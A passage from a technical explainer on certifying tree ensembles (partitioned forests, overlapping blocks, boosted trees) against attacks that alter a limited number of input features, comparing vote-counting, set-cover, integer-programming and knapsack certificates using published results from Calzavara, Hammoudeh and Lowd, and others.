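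The gain with real trees was much smaller, about 9 percentage points instead of 51. In the one-round experiments on the breast-cancer data, accuracy under attacks on two features rose from 0.754 with b = 2 to 0.842 with b = 5, while accuracy without attack was 0.930 in both cases. These scores come from an exact search for attacks, while the 37% and 88% come from the vote count, so they aren't directly comparable.

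One reason is that individual trees don't stay as accurate as b grows. The dataset has 30 features, so each tree gets six when b = 2 but only two or three when b = 5, which leaves it fewer features to combine. If the smaller blocks raised each tree's error rate from 18% to 25%, certified accuracy at b = 5 would be 71% instead of 88%. If they raised the error rate to about 37%, certified accuracy would fall back to 37%, eliminating the whole benefit.

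The errors are also not independent. All the trees are trained on the same patients, and a patient with unusual measurements may cause errors in many of them at once. In the extreme case, all trees are wrong on the same 18% of inputs and right on the rest, so certified accuracy is 82% whether b is 2 or 5. Shared errors make unanimous votes more common, which raises the starting certified accuracy and leaves less to gain from a larger b. This probably partly explains why the five real trees did so much better than 37%.

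### Flat voting and voting by rounds

The hierarchical forest needs a different certificate from the flat one considered so far, because each round casts one vote instead of all trees voting together. A round keeps its correct answer under any k-feature attack if at most b − k of its trees are wrong, and the forest keeps its answer if this holds for more than half of the rounds.

Neither version is always better. With b = 2 and three rounds, there are 15 trees. If an attacker alters one feature, flat voting tolerates up to four wrong trees in any rounds, while voting by rounds requires at least two rounds with at most one wrong tree each.

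| Wrong trees in rounds 1, 2 and 3 | Total wrong | Flat voting | Voting by rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 5 | 7 | no certificate | certificate |
| 2, 2, 0 | 4 | certificate | no certificate |

In the first row, every tree in the third round is wrong, but that round has only one of the three votes, and the other two rounds stay correct. Flat voting counts all five wrong trees, so the correct class leads by only 8 to 7. In the second row, the first two rounds are split 3 to 2, and a single altered feature might flip both. Flat voting also counts the third round's five correct trees, so the correct class leads 11 to 4. Even if the attacker flips all three trees it can reach, the correct class still wins 8 to 7.

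For this forest, voting by rounds can certify an input with at most seven wrong trees, but as few as four can defeat it. It does better than flat voting when the errors are concentrated and worse when they are evenly spread.

If the attacker uses the full budget, k = b, voting by rounds is never worse. The flat certificate then requires fewer than r/2 wrong trees. These can break unanimity in fewer than half of the rounds, so more than half are unanimous, as voting by rounds requires. Voting by rounds can also succeed where the flat certificate fails. With b = 4 and 33 rounds, the flat certificate allows at most 16 wrong trees, while voting by rounds could tolerate 144 if they make up 16 whole rounds of nine and the other 17 rounds are unanimous.

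Assuming independent errors of 18% again, the certified accuracy of a forest with b = 2 works out as follows.

| | One round | Three rounds, flat | Three rounds, by rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One altered feature | 78% | 88% | 87% |
| Two altered features | 37% | 22% | 31% |

As more rounds add trees, the share of wrong trees settles near 18%. That is below the 30% limit for one altered feature (k = 1) but above the 10% limit for two (k = 2). With enough rounds, the flat certificate's coverage would therefore rise to almost every input for k = 1 and fall to almost none for k = 2.

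Yet on the breast-cancer data more rounds helped even at k = b = 2. With flat voting, accuracy under attack rose from 0.754 with one round to 0.842 with 15, probably because real inputs are not all equally hard. If nearly all trees are right about a typical patient, more rounds even out the occasional bad split and bring the share of wrong trees for that patient safely below 10%. Robustness on an input depends on how many trees are wrong about that input, which can't be read from an average error rate over all inputs.

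The choice between the two versions made little difference when Calzavara and colleagues compared them on the breast-cancer data with about 300 trees, for b from 1 to 5 and k from 1 to 3. The exact accuracies under attack differed by at most 0.017. Certified accuracy, from the more precise of their two methods, differed by at most 0.026, or three patients, and neither version was consistently ahead.

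Another experiment showed one large gap. With 30 rounds, b = 1 and two altered features, flat voting scored 0.719 and voting by rounds scored 0.421. Two altered features exceed the design budget, so the count can't certify either version. With 100 rounds, the scores were 0.763 and 0.746, so the gap at 30 rounds is weak evidence that flat voting is better.

### An attacker who picks features at random

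The appendix to the journal version seems to favour voting by rounds more strongly, but it answers a different question. Calzavara and colleagues calculate there how often a forest is right when an attacker who can't see inside it alters b features at random. Suppose the forest has d features in blocks of s each. The probability that the altered features fall in exactly h of the 2b+1 blocks is

Pr(h) = C(2b+1, h) · Σⱼ (−1)ʲ C(h, j) C(s(h−j), b) / C(d, b),

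where j runs from 0 to h and C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m things out of n. The first factor counts the possible groups of h blocks. The sum counts the ways of placing b altered features in such a group so that no block in it is left out. The calculation then assumes that every tree hit by the attacker becomes wrong and that each remaining tree is wrong independently with a fixed probability. The round gives the right answer if at most b of its trees are wrong in total.

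For b = 3, 98 features in seven blocks of 14, and an error rate of 18%, the formula gives these values:

| Blocks hit | Probability | Chance that the round is still right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 92% |
| 2 | 35% | 78% |
| 3 | 63% | 45% |

Weighting the last column by the probabilities gives an expected accuracy of 57%. A certificate for three altered features needs all seven trees to be right, which happens on only 25% of inputs. The figures differ because the random attacker often alters a feature in a block it has already hit, and also alters features used by trees that were already wrong, while an attacker who knows the forest avoids both.

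As rounds are added, the vote is right more often against the random attacker, because 57% is more than half. Calzavara and colleagues simulated up to 101 rounds with about the same settings and found that accuracy improved quickly, with voting by rounds up to 10% ahead of flat voting before the two converged. But under the same assumptions, certified accuracy falls towards zero as rounds are added. With 101 rounds, a certificate by rounds would need at least 51 to be unanimous, and only about a quarter are.

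The random-attacker figure is an average over attacks, but a certificate must hold for every attack. There are 152,096 ways to choose three of the 98 features. If just one of them overturns a prediction, a random attacker picks it less than once in 100,000 attempts, so it barely changes the average. An attacker who knows the forest can pick it every time. Calzavara and colleagues therefore use the calculation only to study how the design behaves as its settings change.

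## Trees that share features: counting how many an attacker can reach

With disjoint blocks and a single round, each altered feature reaches at most one tree. In a forest with several rounds, or one built from random subsets, the same feature occurs in many trees, so certification requires bounding how many trees k altered features can reach. For r rounds, the bound rk is always valid but often too high, because two altered features may fall in the same block in some rounds and reach only one tree there, and some of the trees they reach may already vote for the wrong class. For random subsets, no useful bound exists before the subsets are drawn. Calzavara and colleagues therefore count the trees separately for each input, treating the attacker's choice of features as a covering problem.

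### Choosing features as a covering problem

This example uses a version of the spam filter with six trees, each given a different pair of the four original features. Each tree checks its conditions in the order shown and stops as soon as it can vote.

| Tree | Votes "legitimate" only if the message has |
|---|---|
| 1 | at most 3 links, and an account older than 30 days |
| 2 | at most 5 links, or at most 20% capitals |
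| 3 | more than 100 words, and at most 3 links |
| 4 | an account older than 30 days, and at most 20% capitals |
| 5 | at most 20 words, and an account older than 30 days |
| 6 | at most 20% capitals, and more than 100 words |

The prize message has 7 links, 40% capitals and 60 words, and comes from a two-day-old account, so all six trees vote "spam". If this filter counts a tie as spam, the spammer has to flip at least four votes. Each feature occurs in three trees, so changing one feature can't flip enough votes. But for any two features, five trees use at least one of them, so this simple count gives no certificate for k = 2.

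In general, let w be the number of trees that are wrong about the input, and let S_f be the set of correct trees that use feature f. Calzavara and colleagues assume that the wrong trees stay wrong and that every correct tree becomes wrong if it uses an altered feature. Both assumptions favour the attacker. In a forest of |T| trees with two classes, the attacker must then flip at least

δ = ⌈|T|/2⌉ − w

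correct trees, where the brackets mean rounding up. This is possible only if some k of the sets S_f contain at least δ different trees between them. The formula counts a tie as a success for the attacker. In the example a tie goes to the correct class, so δ is 4 instead of 3.

This is the partial set cover problem of covering a required number of elements with as few sets as possible. In the preprint, Calzavara and colleagues instead ask how many trees k sets can cover at most, which leads to the same certificate. An operator who doesn't know an input's true class can use the trees that vote for the winning class in place of the trees that vote correctly, and the result then certifies that the prediction stays the same.

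### Leaving out tests that cannot matter

A tree may contain a feature but not test it on a given input. The prize message has too many links, so its path through tree 1 ends before account age is tested, and changing only the account age has no effect on that tree's vote. Calzavara and colleagues therefore put a tree in S_f only if the input's path through that tree tests f. In the example, links now reach trees 1 and 2, account age reaches tree 4, capitals reach trees 2 and 6, and length reaches trees 3 and 5. This still doesn't certify the vote for k = 2, because links and length together reach four trees.

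The direction of a change matters too. Tree 3 can change its vote only if the message gets longer, and tree 5 only if it gets shorter. For each feature, Calzavara and colleagues split the set in two:

- S_f⁺ contains the correct trees whose path includes a test x_f ≤ v that the input passes. The attacker has to raise x_f to change the result of that test.
- S_f⁻ contains the correct trees whose path includes such a test that the input fails. Here the attacker has to lower x_f.

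If a path tests a feature twice with opposite results, the tree belongs in both sets. The attacker can use only one set per feature, because a feature's value can't both rise and fall.

| Change to the prize message | Trees it might flip |
|---|---|
| Fewer links | 1, 2 |
| Older account | 4 |
| Fewer capitals | 2, 6 |
| More words | 3 |
| Fewer words | 5 |

No two compatible changes now reach more than three trees, which proves that the message stays "spam" under any attack on two features.

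### Why a cover does not prove an attack

This certificate is based on Proposition 2 of Calzavara and colleagues. If the forest classifies an input correctly and some attack on at most k features succeeds, then we can choose at most k of the sets S_f⁺ and S_f⁻, never both for the same feature, that together contain at least δ trees.

To prove this, take a successful attack. For each altered feature f, choose S_f⁺ if the attacker raised its value and S_f⁻ if the attacker lowered it. This gives at most k sets. Take any tree that was correct before the attack and is wrong after it. The altered input must leave the original path at some test, which can happen only if the attacker moved the tested feature across the threshold. The tree therefore belongs to one of the chosen sets. Since a successful attack flips at least δ correct trees, the chosen sets together contain at least δ trees.

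So if no such cover exists, no attack exists. But a cover can exist without an attack, because a tree that leaves its original path may reach another leaf with the same label. In the example, fewer links, fewer capitals and an older account together cover trees 1, 2, 4 and 6, and flipping all four would change the majority. But after all three changes, tree 6 tests the length, which is only 60 words, and still votes "spam". The vote is tied at three each, and the message stays "spam". The other three ways of choosing three features also flip at most three trees. The message is therefore safe against changes to any three features, although the cover count proves this for only two.

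### Two bounds and an exact check

Calzavara and colleagues propose two ways to show that no large enough cover exists. The fast bound takes the larger of S_f⁺ and S_f⁻ for each feature and adds up the sizes of the k largest of these sets. If the sum is below δ, the input is safe. The sum may count a tree more than once, so it can be too high but never too low. For the prize message and k = 2, the fast bound adds two trees for links and two for capitals, counts tree 2 twice and fails to certify the message.

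The exhaustive bound counts the distinct trees in every permitted combination of up to k sets. Links and capitals together cover only three trees, so this bound does certify the message.

An exact answer requires brute force, running the forest on altered inputs. The search needs only finitely many inputs because moving a value within the gap between two neighbouring thresholds doesn't change any test result. For each altered feature, it tries every threshold and one value above the largest. The 300 trees in the breast-cancer experiments have up to eight leaves each, so there are about 2,100 tests in total, or about 70 thresholds per feature if all thresholds differ. With three altered features, brute force may have to try about 1.5 billion inputs, while the exhaustive bound checks 32,480 combinations of three sets.

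Calzavara and colleagues combine all three methods. They try the fast bound on each input first, then the exhaustive bound if the fast bound fails, and brute force if both fail. This gives the exact accuracy under attack.

The table compares this exact accuracy with the two lower bounds on the breast-cancer data, for forests of about 300 trees with flat voting.

| Design budget b | Altered features k | Exact | Exhaustive bound | Fast bound |
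|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.842 | 0.833 | 0.825 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.649 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.860 | 0.851 | 0.842 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.781 | 0.763 | 0.737 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.816 | 0.816 | 0.807 |

One patient accounts for about 0.009 of the accuracy, so for b = 2 and k = 2 the bounds are one and two patients below the exact accuracy. The gaps were wider in the preprint, which used about 100 trees and a different test set. For the same b and k, the exact accuracy there was 0.870 and the bounds were 0.835 and 0.820.

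At b = 2 and k = 3, neither bound certifies any of the 114 patients, although about 74 are in fact safe. Calzavara and colleagues explain that a large enough cover always exists once k exceeds b. This is easy to check for this forest if every tree that uses an altered feature counts as reached. Three features picked at random reach 150.4 of the 300 trees on average, so some choice of three reaches at least 151. The argument no longer works if only tests on the input's path count, so a forest with several rounds could in principle certify some inputs beyond its design budget. None did here, possibly because training puts the most informative test at the top of the tree, where it lies on every path, so a few strong features can reach almost every tree that contains them.

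The running times show where the work goes. All figures are averages per input.

| | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force alone | 264 ms | 1,053 ms | 3,635 s |
| Whole cascade | 27 ms | 166 ms | 36 s |
| Fast bound within the cascade | 2.7 ms | 3.2 ms | 3.3 ms |
| Exhaustive bound within the cascade | 0.8 ms | 2.0 ms | 29.7 ms |
| Share of inputs left for brute force | 2% | 7% | 18% |

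At k = 3 the cascade is about 100 times faster, even though almost a fifth of the inputs still need brute force. This is probably because most of those inputs are vulnerable, and the search can stop at the first successful attack. On a safe input the search has to try every possible attack, but the bounds remove most of the safe inputs beforehand.

Someone who needs only a lower bound can skip the last step. Computing the two bounds then takes about 33 milliseconds per input at k = 3, roughly 100,000 times faster than brute force alone.

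Only the fast bound is feasible on larger problems. There are more than 10³⁹ ways to pick 20 of the 784 pixels in a handwritten digit, which rules out both brute force and the exhaustive bound. Calzavara and colleagues used the fast bound on these images and report that forests separating two digits keep reasonable accuracy even when an attacker alters more than 20 pixels.

### Disjoint blocks against random subsets

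The covering method works for any forest, so it also allows a fairer test of whether disjoint blocks beat random subsets, in which trees in both forests should have the same number of features. On the breast-cancer data, a partitioned forest with b = 2 and a random subspace forest with 20% of the features per tree both give each tree six of the 30 features. With 300 trees in each forest, a feature appears in 60 trees on average, and a randomly chosen pair or triple of features also reaches the same average number of trees in both forests.

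Splitting the features into disjoint blocks limits how many trees an attacker can reach in the worst case, but doesn't reduce the average. In the partitioned forest, every feature appears in exactly 60 trees, so two features together reach at most 120. In the random subspace forest, the number of trees per feature varies with a standard deviation of about 7. A rough calculation puts the most common feature in about 74 trees and the reach of the worst pair at about 130. The partitioned forest can therefore certify any input against two altered features if at most 29 trees are wrong, compared with about 20 for a typical random subspace forest.

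The measured accuracies fit this modest difference. Under attacks on three features, the forest with b = 2 scored 0.649 and the random subspace forest scored 0.658, a difference of one patient. In the preprint, the two kinds of forest scored within two percentage points of each other on all three datasets under attacks on one or two features.

Calzavara and colleagues report that forests with b = 5 lead forests trained on random subsets by 15 to 20 points at k = 3. Each tree in the b = 5 forests sees at most three features, so part of the lead may come from smaller subsets rather than from disjointness. Smaller subsets may not explain all of it, because when Calzavara and colleagues tuned the random subspace forests, 20% of the features per tree did better on the validation data than 10%, which is close to the 9% that b = 5 implies. They give no test score for the 10% setting, so the two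 effects are hard to separate.

### Overlapping blocks in other ensembles

Hammoudeh and Lowd normally use a single round of disjoint blocks, but in an appendix they let members share features. They adapt finite aggregation from *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022), which defends against poisoned training records. Instead of T blocks, the developer makes φT smaller ones and trains φT members. Each member receives φ blocks, and each block goes to φ members. Each member still uses 1/T of the features, and an altered feature still reaches 1/T of the members. A partitioned forest has the same proportions, with 2b+1 in place of T and the number of rounds in place of φ.

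For the winning class c and a rival c′, let n_c(l) be the number of members that use block l and vote for c. Altering block l can shrink the lead of c over c′ by at most

φ + n_c(l) − n_c′(l).

This applies the worst-case count behind the margin condition to the φ members that use the block. The prediction is safe against k altered features if the k largest of these values add up to at most the lead, or to less than the lead if c′ would win a tie. Hammoudeh and Lowd have to check every rival, because the runner-up is no longer always the easiest one for an attacker to make win. With two classes, each value is twice the number of correct members that use the block, and the test matches the fast bound of Calzavara and colleagues without the refinements for path and direction.

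Wang and colleagues explain why overlap can improve a certificate. With disjoint blocks, the attacker can target members that all vote for the winner, and each altered feature may shrink the lead by two votes out of T. With overlap, the members that share a block often disagree. If φ = 10 and seven of those ten members vote for the winner and three for the rival, altering the block shrinks the lead by at most 14 votes out of 10T, equivalent to 1.4 out of T.

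Hammoudeh and Lowd measured a small gain. The table shows certified accuracy in percent on CIFAR10 with T = 25.

| Altered pixels | Random disjoint blocks | Overlapping blocks, φ = 40 | Disjoint blocks in a regular pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.1 | 73.7 | 76.1 |
| 4 | 60.8 | 64.3 | 67.6 |
| 8 | 42.5 | 45.8 | 53.0 |
| 12 | 14.2 | 12.7 | 25.0 |

Overlap added at most 3.5 points over random disjoint blocks, but it took 1,000 networks instead of 25, and the regular pattern did better without extra networks. With T = 115, φ can't exceed 8, because there can't be more small blocks than the 1,024 pixels. With that T, the gain at ten altered pixels was only 0.6 points.

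Overlap is more clearly useful on tabular data, where pixel patterns don't apply. Hammoudeh and Lowd predicted temperatures from weather records with T = 11, repeating the experiment ten times. Overlap with φ = 11 raised certified accuracy by about two to three points for one to four altered features and lowered it by two points for five. At five altered features, it also reduced the standard deviation between repetitions from 4.4 to 1.3 points, so the result depends less on how the features happen to be split.

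The losses at the largest budgets probably come from the proof method. The certificate is tight when blocks are disjoint, but when they overlap, the sum may count the same member several times, and this error grows with each altered feature.

### How much the hardness matters

Hammoudeh and Lowd note that computing the best possible certificate for overlapping blocks is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case in reasonable time. They proved this in an earlier paper, *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* (2022), for blocks of training data that several models share, but the covering problem is the same.

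A greedy search is an obvious shortcut. It repeatedly adds the feature that reaches the most remaining trees. Its result is not a safe certificate on its own, because an attacker may need fewer features than the search found. The developer has to divide the result by a correction factor, and Hammoudeh and Lowd found that this usually cancels the benefit of overlap. For a unanimous forest of 300 trees in which each feature occurs in 60 trees, their formula gives a factor of about 4.2. If the greedy search needs four features to overturn the vote, the developer can conclude only that an attacker needs at least one.

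Hammoudeh and Lowd instead pass the problem to an integer-programming solver, a general tool for optimising whole-number choices. Adapted to the sets S_f⁺ and S_f⁻ of a forest, the program has a variable u_f for raising feature f, a variable l_f for lowering it and a variable z_t for flipping tree t, each equal to 0 or 1:

minimise Σ_f (u_f + l_f), subject to

- u_f + l_f ≤ 1 for every feature f;
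- z_t ≤ Σ u_f (over all f with t in S_f⁺) + Σ l_f (over all f with t in S_f⁻) for every correct tree t;
- Σ_t z_t ≥ δ.

If an attacker must alter at least m features to reach enough trees to change the majority vote, the forest's prediction is safe against m − 1 altered features. Solvers reportedly often find m within a few seconds. A solver that runs out of time can usually still give a guaranteed lower bound on m, which is enough for a valid but smaller certificate.

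Hammoudeh and Lowd object to the certification method of Calzavara and colleagues because of the same hardness, describing the method as NP-complete in the worst case. That description is correct for finding the largest cover, which a certificate doesn't require. The fast bound only involves sorting and adding, like the bound Hammoudeh and Lowd use for overlapping blocks, and in the table above it was at most five patients short of the exact result whenever k did not exceed b. The objection matters more for the exhaustive bound at large budgets, because with 30 features the number of combinations grows from 32,480 at k = 3 to about 4.6 million at k = 5 and 31 billion at k = 10.

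The design for b = 3 gave useful certificates for both two and three altered features. This contradicts their other objection, that each forest certifies only one level of robustness, so a developer may have to train a new forest for every budget. An operator can also find a certified radius for each input by raising k step by step until the fast bound fails. The design budget still matters, because the forest with b = 2 certified nobody at k = 3.

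A developer can avoid the covering problem by using a single round. Each set then contains at most one tree, and the fast bound equals the size of the largest cover. But this gives up the benefit of averaging over several splits.

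## Certificates that use the inside of the trees

With one round of disjoint blocks, the counting certificate assumes that an attacker can flip any tree's vote by altering a single feature. Anyone who has the forest can check this for each tree, because a tree's tests determine how it votes on each input. Some votes take two or three altered features to flip, and accounting for this can make the certified radius larger.

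### The cost of flipping one tree

A tree's flip distance for a message is the smallest number of features that an attacker must alter to change the tree's vote. Suppose one tree in a partitioned spam filter uses only links and attachments. It votes "spam" if a message has more than 3 links and at least one attachment, and "legitimate" otherwise. For a message with 7 links and no attachment, the flip distance is 1, because adding an attachment changes the vote. For a message with 1 link and no attachment, it is 2, because the attacker has to alter both features.

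The tests on the path to a leaf set a range of permitted values for each feature. To reach that leaf, an attacker has to change only the features whose current values are outside these ranges. The minimum number of features the attacker must change to flip the tree's vote is the smallest count of such features among the leaves with a different label. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) gives an algorithm that finds this minimum in a single pass through the tree, updating the count at each test.

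The flip cost can't exceed the depth of the tree or the number of features in its block, and it is often 1. This happens when the last test on the input's path separates two leaves with different labels, because the attacker can flip the vote by moving the tested feature just across the threshold, without changing any earlier test result. The flip cost can be higher when neighbouring leaves share a label. For the message with 1 link, for example, adding links only leads to another "legitimate" leaf.

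### Adding up the costs

When the blocks are disjoint, altering a feature to flip one tree has no effect on the others, so the costs add. Let q be the number of votes an attacker must flip to change the result, which is one more than the radius obtained by counting votes. Sort the flip costs of the trees that vote for the winning class, so that c₁ ≤ c₂ ≤ c₃ and so on. With two classes and one round, the certified radius is then exactly

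c₁ + c₂ + … + c_q − 1.

If five trees vote unanimously and flipping them takes 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3 feature changes respectively, an attacker must change at least 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 features to flip the three trees needed to overturn the majority. The radius is therefore 3, while counting votes gives only 2.

The formula is exact. Any successful attack flips at least q of the winner's trees, and in each of their blocks it alters at least the minimum number of features needed to flip that tree. No feature lies in two blocks, so the attack alters at least c₁ + … + c_q features in total. An attacker can also succeed with exactly this number by flipping the q trees that require the fewest changes, altering as few features as possible in each.

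This formula is deduced rather than taken from a published experiment. Calzavara and Cazzaro's group also sort and add the sizes of the changes needed to flip each tree's vote, but for a wider class of forests. They note that this class includes forests whose trees use separate features, but they measured only attacks with a limit on the size of the changes.

The one-round experiments on the breast-cancer data show a gain in some cases but not in others. With five trees, some predictions stayed correct under every attack on three features, so overturning any of them requires changing at least four. With three trees, no prediction stayed correct under attacks on two features. So whenever all three trees were right about a patient, at least two of them could each be flipped by changing one feature, even though each tree had ten features to choose from.

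With r rounds, one altered feature can help to flip up to r trees at once, so the formula is no longer exact. The costs still give a valid bound. Each flipped tree uses at least as many altered features as its flip cost, and each altered feature belongs to at most r trees. A successful attack on k features therefore requires

c₁ + c₂ + … + c_q ≤ rk.

In the earlier example, a forest with 33 rounds and 297 trees votes 250 to 47. An attacker has to flip 102 votes, and four altered features can reach up to 132 trees, so counting votes certifies a radius of only 3. But if 31 of the 102 votes that are easiest to flip require altering two features each and the rest require one, the total is 133, which exceeds 132, so the radius rises to 4.

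If each round casts one vote instead, the developer can compute each round's exact radius separately. No attack on k features can change the forest's answer if more than half of the rounds vote for that answer with a radius of at least k.

### Several classes and the knapsack problem

With three or more classes, sorting the trees by how many features must change to flip each vote is not enough, because an attacker can also weaken the winner by moving its votes to a third class. Suppose eleven trees vote 6 for "legitimate", 4 for "spam" and 1 for "fraud", and "spam" wins ties. The attacker can make "spam" win by switching one tree from "legitimate" to "spam" or two trees from "legitimate" to "fraud". If switching a tree to "spam" requires changing three features but switching it to "fraud" requires changing only one, the attacker can win by changing two features instead of three.

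*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem for a different attack, in which the attacker changes the labels of some training records. Its method, EnsembleCert, applies to ensembles whose members each train on a separate share of the records. Each label affects only one member, so the number of label changes needed to flip several members' votes is again the sum of the numbers needed to flip each one.

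Let ρ(i, c) be the smallest number of label changes that makes member i vote for class c, which is 0 for its present class. Let v(i, c) be 1 if member i votes for c after the attack and 0 otherwise. To find the cheapest way of making class c′ win, EnsembleCert minimises

Σ ρ(i, c) · v(i, c), summed over all members i and classes c, subject to

- Σ v(i, c) = 1, summed over c, for every member i;
- Σ v(i, c′) − Σ v(i, c) ≥ t(c), summed over i, for every class c other than c′.

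The term t(c) is 1 if c would win a tie against c′ and 0 otherwise. The certified radius is one less than the smallest result over all rivals c′.

Solving this directly can take exponential time. Mohgaonkar and colleagues prove that c′ only needs to overtake the current winner, not every class. If a third class ends up ahead of both, the attack has already changed the prediction, so the minimum number of label changes over all rivals stays the same. The remaining task is a multiple-choice knapsack problem, in which the attacker picks one option for each member, and each option requires a certain number of label changes and reduces the winner's lead over c′ by zero, one or two votes. The computing time per rival grows only with the square of the number of members.

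The same program works for trees with disjoint blocks if the developer replaces ρ(i, c) with the number of features an attacker must alter to reach a leaf labelled c in tree i.

On the CIFAR-10 images, Mohgaonkar and colleagues certified a median of 219 label changes with 10 members, meaning that half of the correctly classified test images withstood at least that many. With 1,000 members the median was 173. Using the members' flip costs thus let them certify up to 26.5% more label changes with a hundredth as many members. On the MNIST digits, the median was 356 with 12 members and 82 with 1,200.

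The members were infinitely wide neural networks, an idealisation that behaves like a simpler model whose flip costs are easier to compute. The results also depend on strong regularisation, which makes a model less sensitive to individual training records. With weak regularisation, adding members at first increased the median. As the members' shares shrink, a single label change becomes enough to flip a vote, and the certificate converges to the one from counting votes.

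Checking the inside of the trees can improve a certificate much less when the trees are small. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, each of the ten members had about 5,000 labels, and overturning the median prediction took more than 20 label changes per member on average. Flipping the vote of a tree with three features never takes more than three feature changes, so checking the trees can at most triple the number of features an attacker is known to need.

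### Why ordinary forests are harder

In an ordinary forest, many trees test the same features, so a change that flips one tree may prevent the attacker from flipping another. Kantchelian and colleagues translated the logic puzzle 3-SAT into a forest to prove that this makes the exact problem NP-complete. The task in 3-SAT is to find values for variables that satisfy every condition in a list, where a typical condition is "A is true, or B is false, or C is true".

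Each variable becomes a feature, where a value above 0.5 means "true", and each condition becomes a tree. One path through the tree describes the only case in which the condition fails. The leaf at the end of that path has a score of minus the number of conditions, and every other leaf has a score of 1. The total is positive only if every condition holds, so finding an input with a positive total solves the puzzle.

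A small change extends the proof to majority votes. Each of the m conditions gets a tree that votes +1 if the condition holds and −1 if it fails, and another m − 1 trees always vote −1. The total is then +1 if all conditions hold and negative otherwise.

The puzzle is hard because the conditions share variables. If each variable appeared in only one condition, it would be easy to satisfy the conditions one at a time. Disjoint blocks make a forest easy to verify for the same reason.

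NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and the forests that people actually train may be easier. Kantchelian and colleagues therefore pass the problem to an integer-programming solver. Their program has a variable for every distinct test in the forest, which is 1 if the altered input passes the test, and a variable for every leaf, which is 1 if the altered input reaches it. The constraints ensure three things:

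- Tests on the same feature agree, so a message with at most 3 links also has at most 5.
- The input reaches exactly one leaf in each tree, in accordance with the test results.
- The total of the leaf scores gives a different class.

The solver then minimises the size of the change. To count altered features, the program uses a term for each feature that is 0 if its value stays between the same two thresholds and 1 otherwise. For a message with 4 links and thresholds at 3 and 5, this term is 1 − p₅ + p₃, where p₅ and p₃ are the variables for "at most 5 links" and "at most 3 links". The program can also weight features differently if some are harder for the attacker to alter.

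The exact solutions showed that boosted trees and random forests were consistently easier to evade than the linear models, neural networks and other classifiers that Kantchelian and colleagues tested on a digit-recognition task. The tree ensembles were nevertheless competitive in accuracy.

### Keeping thresholds apart

Separate features are not the only way to make the costs add. If an attacker can change each feature by at most ε, two trees may share a feature as long as their thresholds are far enough apart. Calzavara, Cazzaro and their co-authors call a forest large-spread if

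|v − v′| > 2ε

for any thresholds v and v′ that two different trees apply to the same feature.

In an example from their paper, three trees have thresholds of 10, 12 and 17 on one feature, and the attacker can change its value by up to 2. If the value is 11, lowering it can flip the first tree and raising it can flip the second, but no single change flips both. Checking each tree separately would therefore count two flips when the attacker can cause only one. This overcounting can't happen with the thresholds 12 and 17, because they are more than 4 apart and no value is within 2 of both.

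In a large-spread forest, an attacker can therefore use each feature against only one tree and combine attacks on different trees without conflict. The verifier finds the smallest successful attack on each tree, sorts these attacks by size and combines the smallest ones. Its running time is proportional to N + m log m for N nodes and m trees. If the attacker may change every feature by up to ε, the verifier only has to count the trees that are already wrong or that the attacker can flip individually.

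Ordinary training does not produce such forests. In the random forests that Calzavara and colleagues trained, every pair of trees violated the condition, probably because the trees repeatedly used the same thresholds on the same important features. Their algorithm trains more trees than it needs, selects those with the fewest conflicts and pushes the remaining conflicting thresholds apart. It can also first split the features among groups of trees, which prevents conflicts between groups.

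The table shows the results for 101 trees of depth 6 and the largest changes that they tested.

| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary forest | Accuracy, large-spread | Under attack, ordinary forest | Under attack, large-spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing images | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.51 ± 0.01 | 0.89 |
| Handwritten digits, 2 or 6 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.67 ± 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Malware | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
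| Web spam | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

The digit classifier loses no accuracy, but the malware and spam detectors lose nine or ten points, and the spam detector's accuracy under attack rises by only one point. The reliable benefit is faster verification. Checking all the test digits took 129 seconds, while an existing verifier took 14,448 seconds on the ordinary forest and left 190 images undecided.

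Spreading the thresholds doesn't help against a k-feature attack, because an attacker who can change a feature by any amount can cross every threshold on it. The large-spread condition requires the thresholds that different trees use for the same feature to be more than 2k apart, but when distance counts altered features, they are at most 1 apart. No two trees can therefore share a feature, so a large-spread forest becomes a forest with disjoint blocks.

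### Boosted trees with separate features

In *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues extend the method to boosted ensembles, which add up numerical scores. Their experiments include k-feature attacks, so they show what exact verification achieves against these attacks when trees share no features.

The attacker now has to weigh cost against effect, because one tree may be cheap to attack but barely change the total, while another is expensive and changes it a lot. This again leads to a knapsack problem. For each leaf ℓ, let w(ℓ) be the number of features the attacker must alter to reach it, and let g(ℓ) be the resulting shift of the score towards the wrong class. The largest shift that an attacker can achieve in the first i trees with at most j altered features is

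M(i, j) = max{ M(i−1, j), M(i−1, j − w(ℓ)) + g(ℓ) },

where the maximum covers all leaves ℓ of tree i with w(ℓ) ≤ j. The calculation starts from M(0, j) = 0. If M(m, k) for all m trees is too small to push the total across the decision threshold, no k-feature attack can succeed.

The training algorithm records which thresholds the earlier trees use and excludes any new threshold that would violate the spread condition. For k-feature attacks, the definition implies that no two trees may use the same feature. The table compares the resulting ensembles with ordinary boosted ensembles, for which an integer-programming solver had ten seconds per input.

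| Dataset | Altered features k | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, separate features | Under attack, ordinary | Under attack, separate features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing images | 1 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Clothing images | 3 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Handwritten digits | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.77 ± 0.21 | 0.99 |
| Handwritten digits | 3 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.44 ± 0.21 | 0.96 |
| Web spam | 1 | 0.99 | 0.96 | unknown | 0.91 |
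| Web spam | 3 | 0.99 | 0.96 | unknown | 0.79 |

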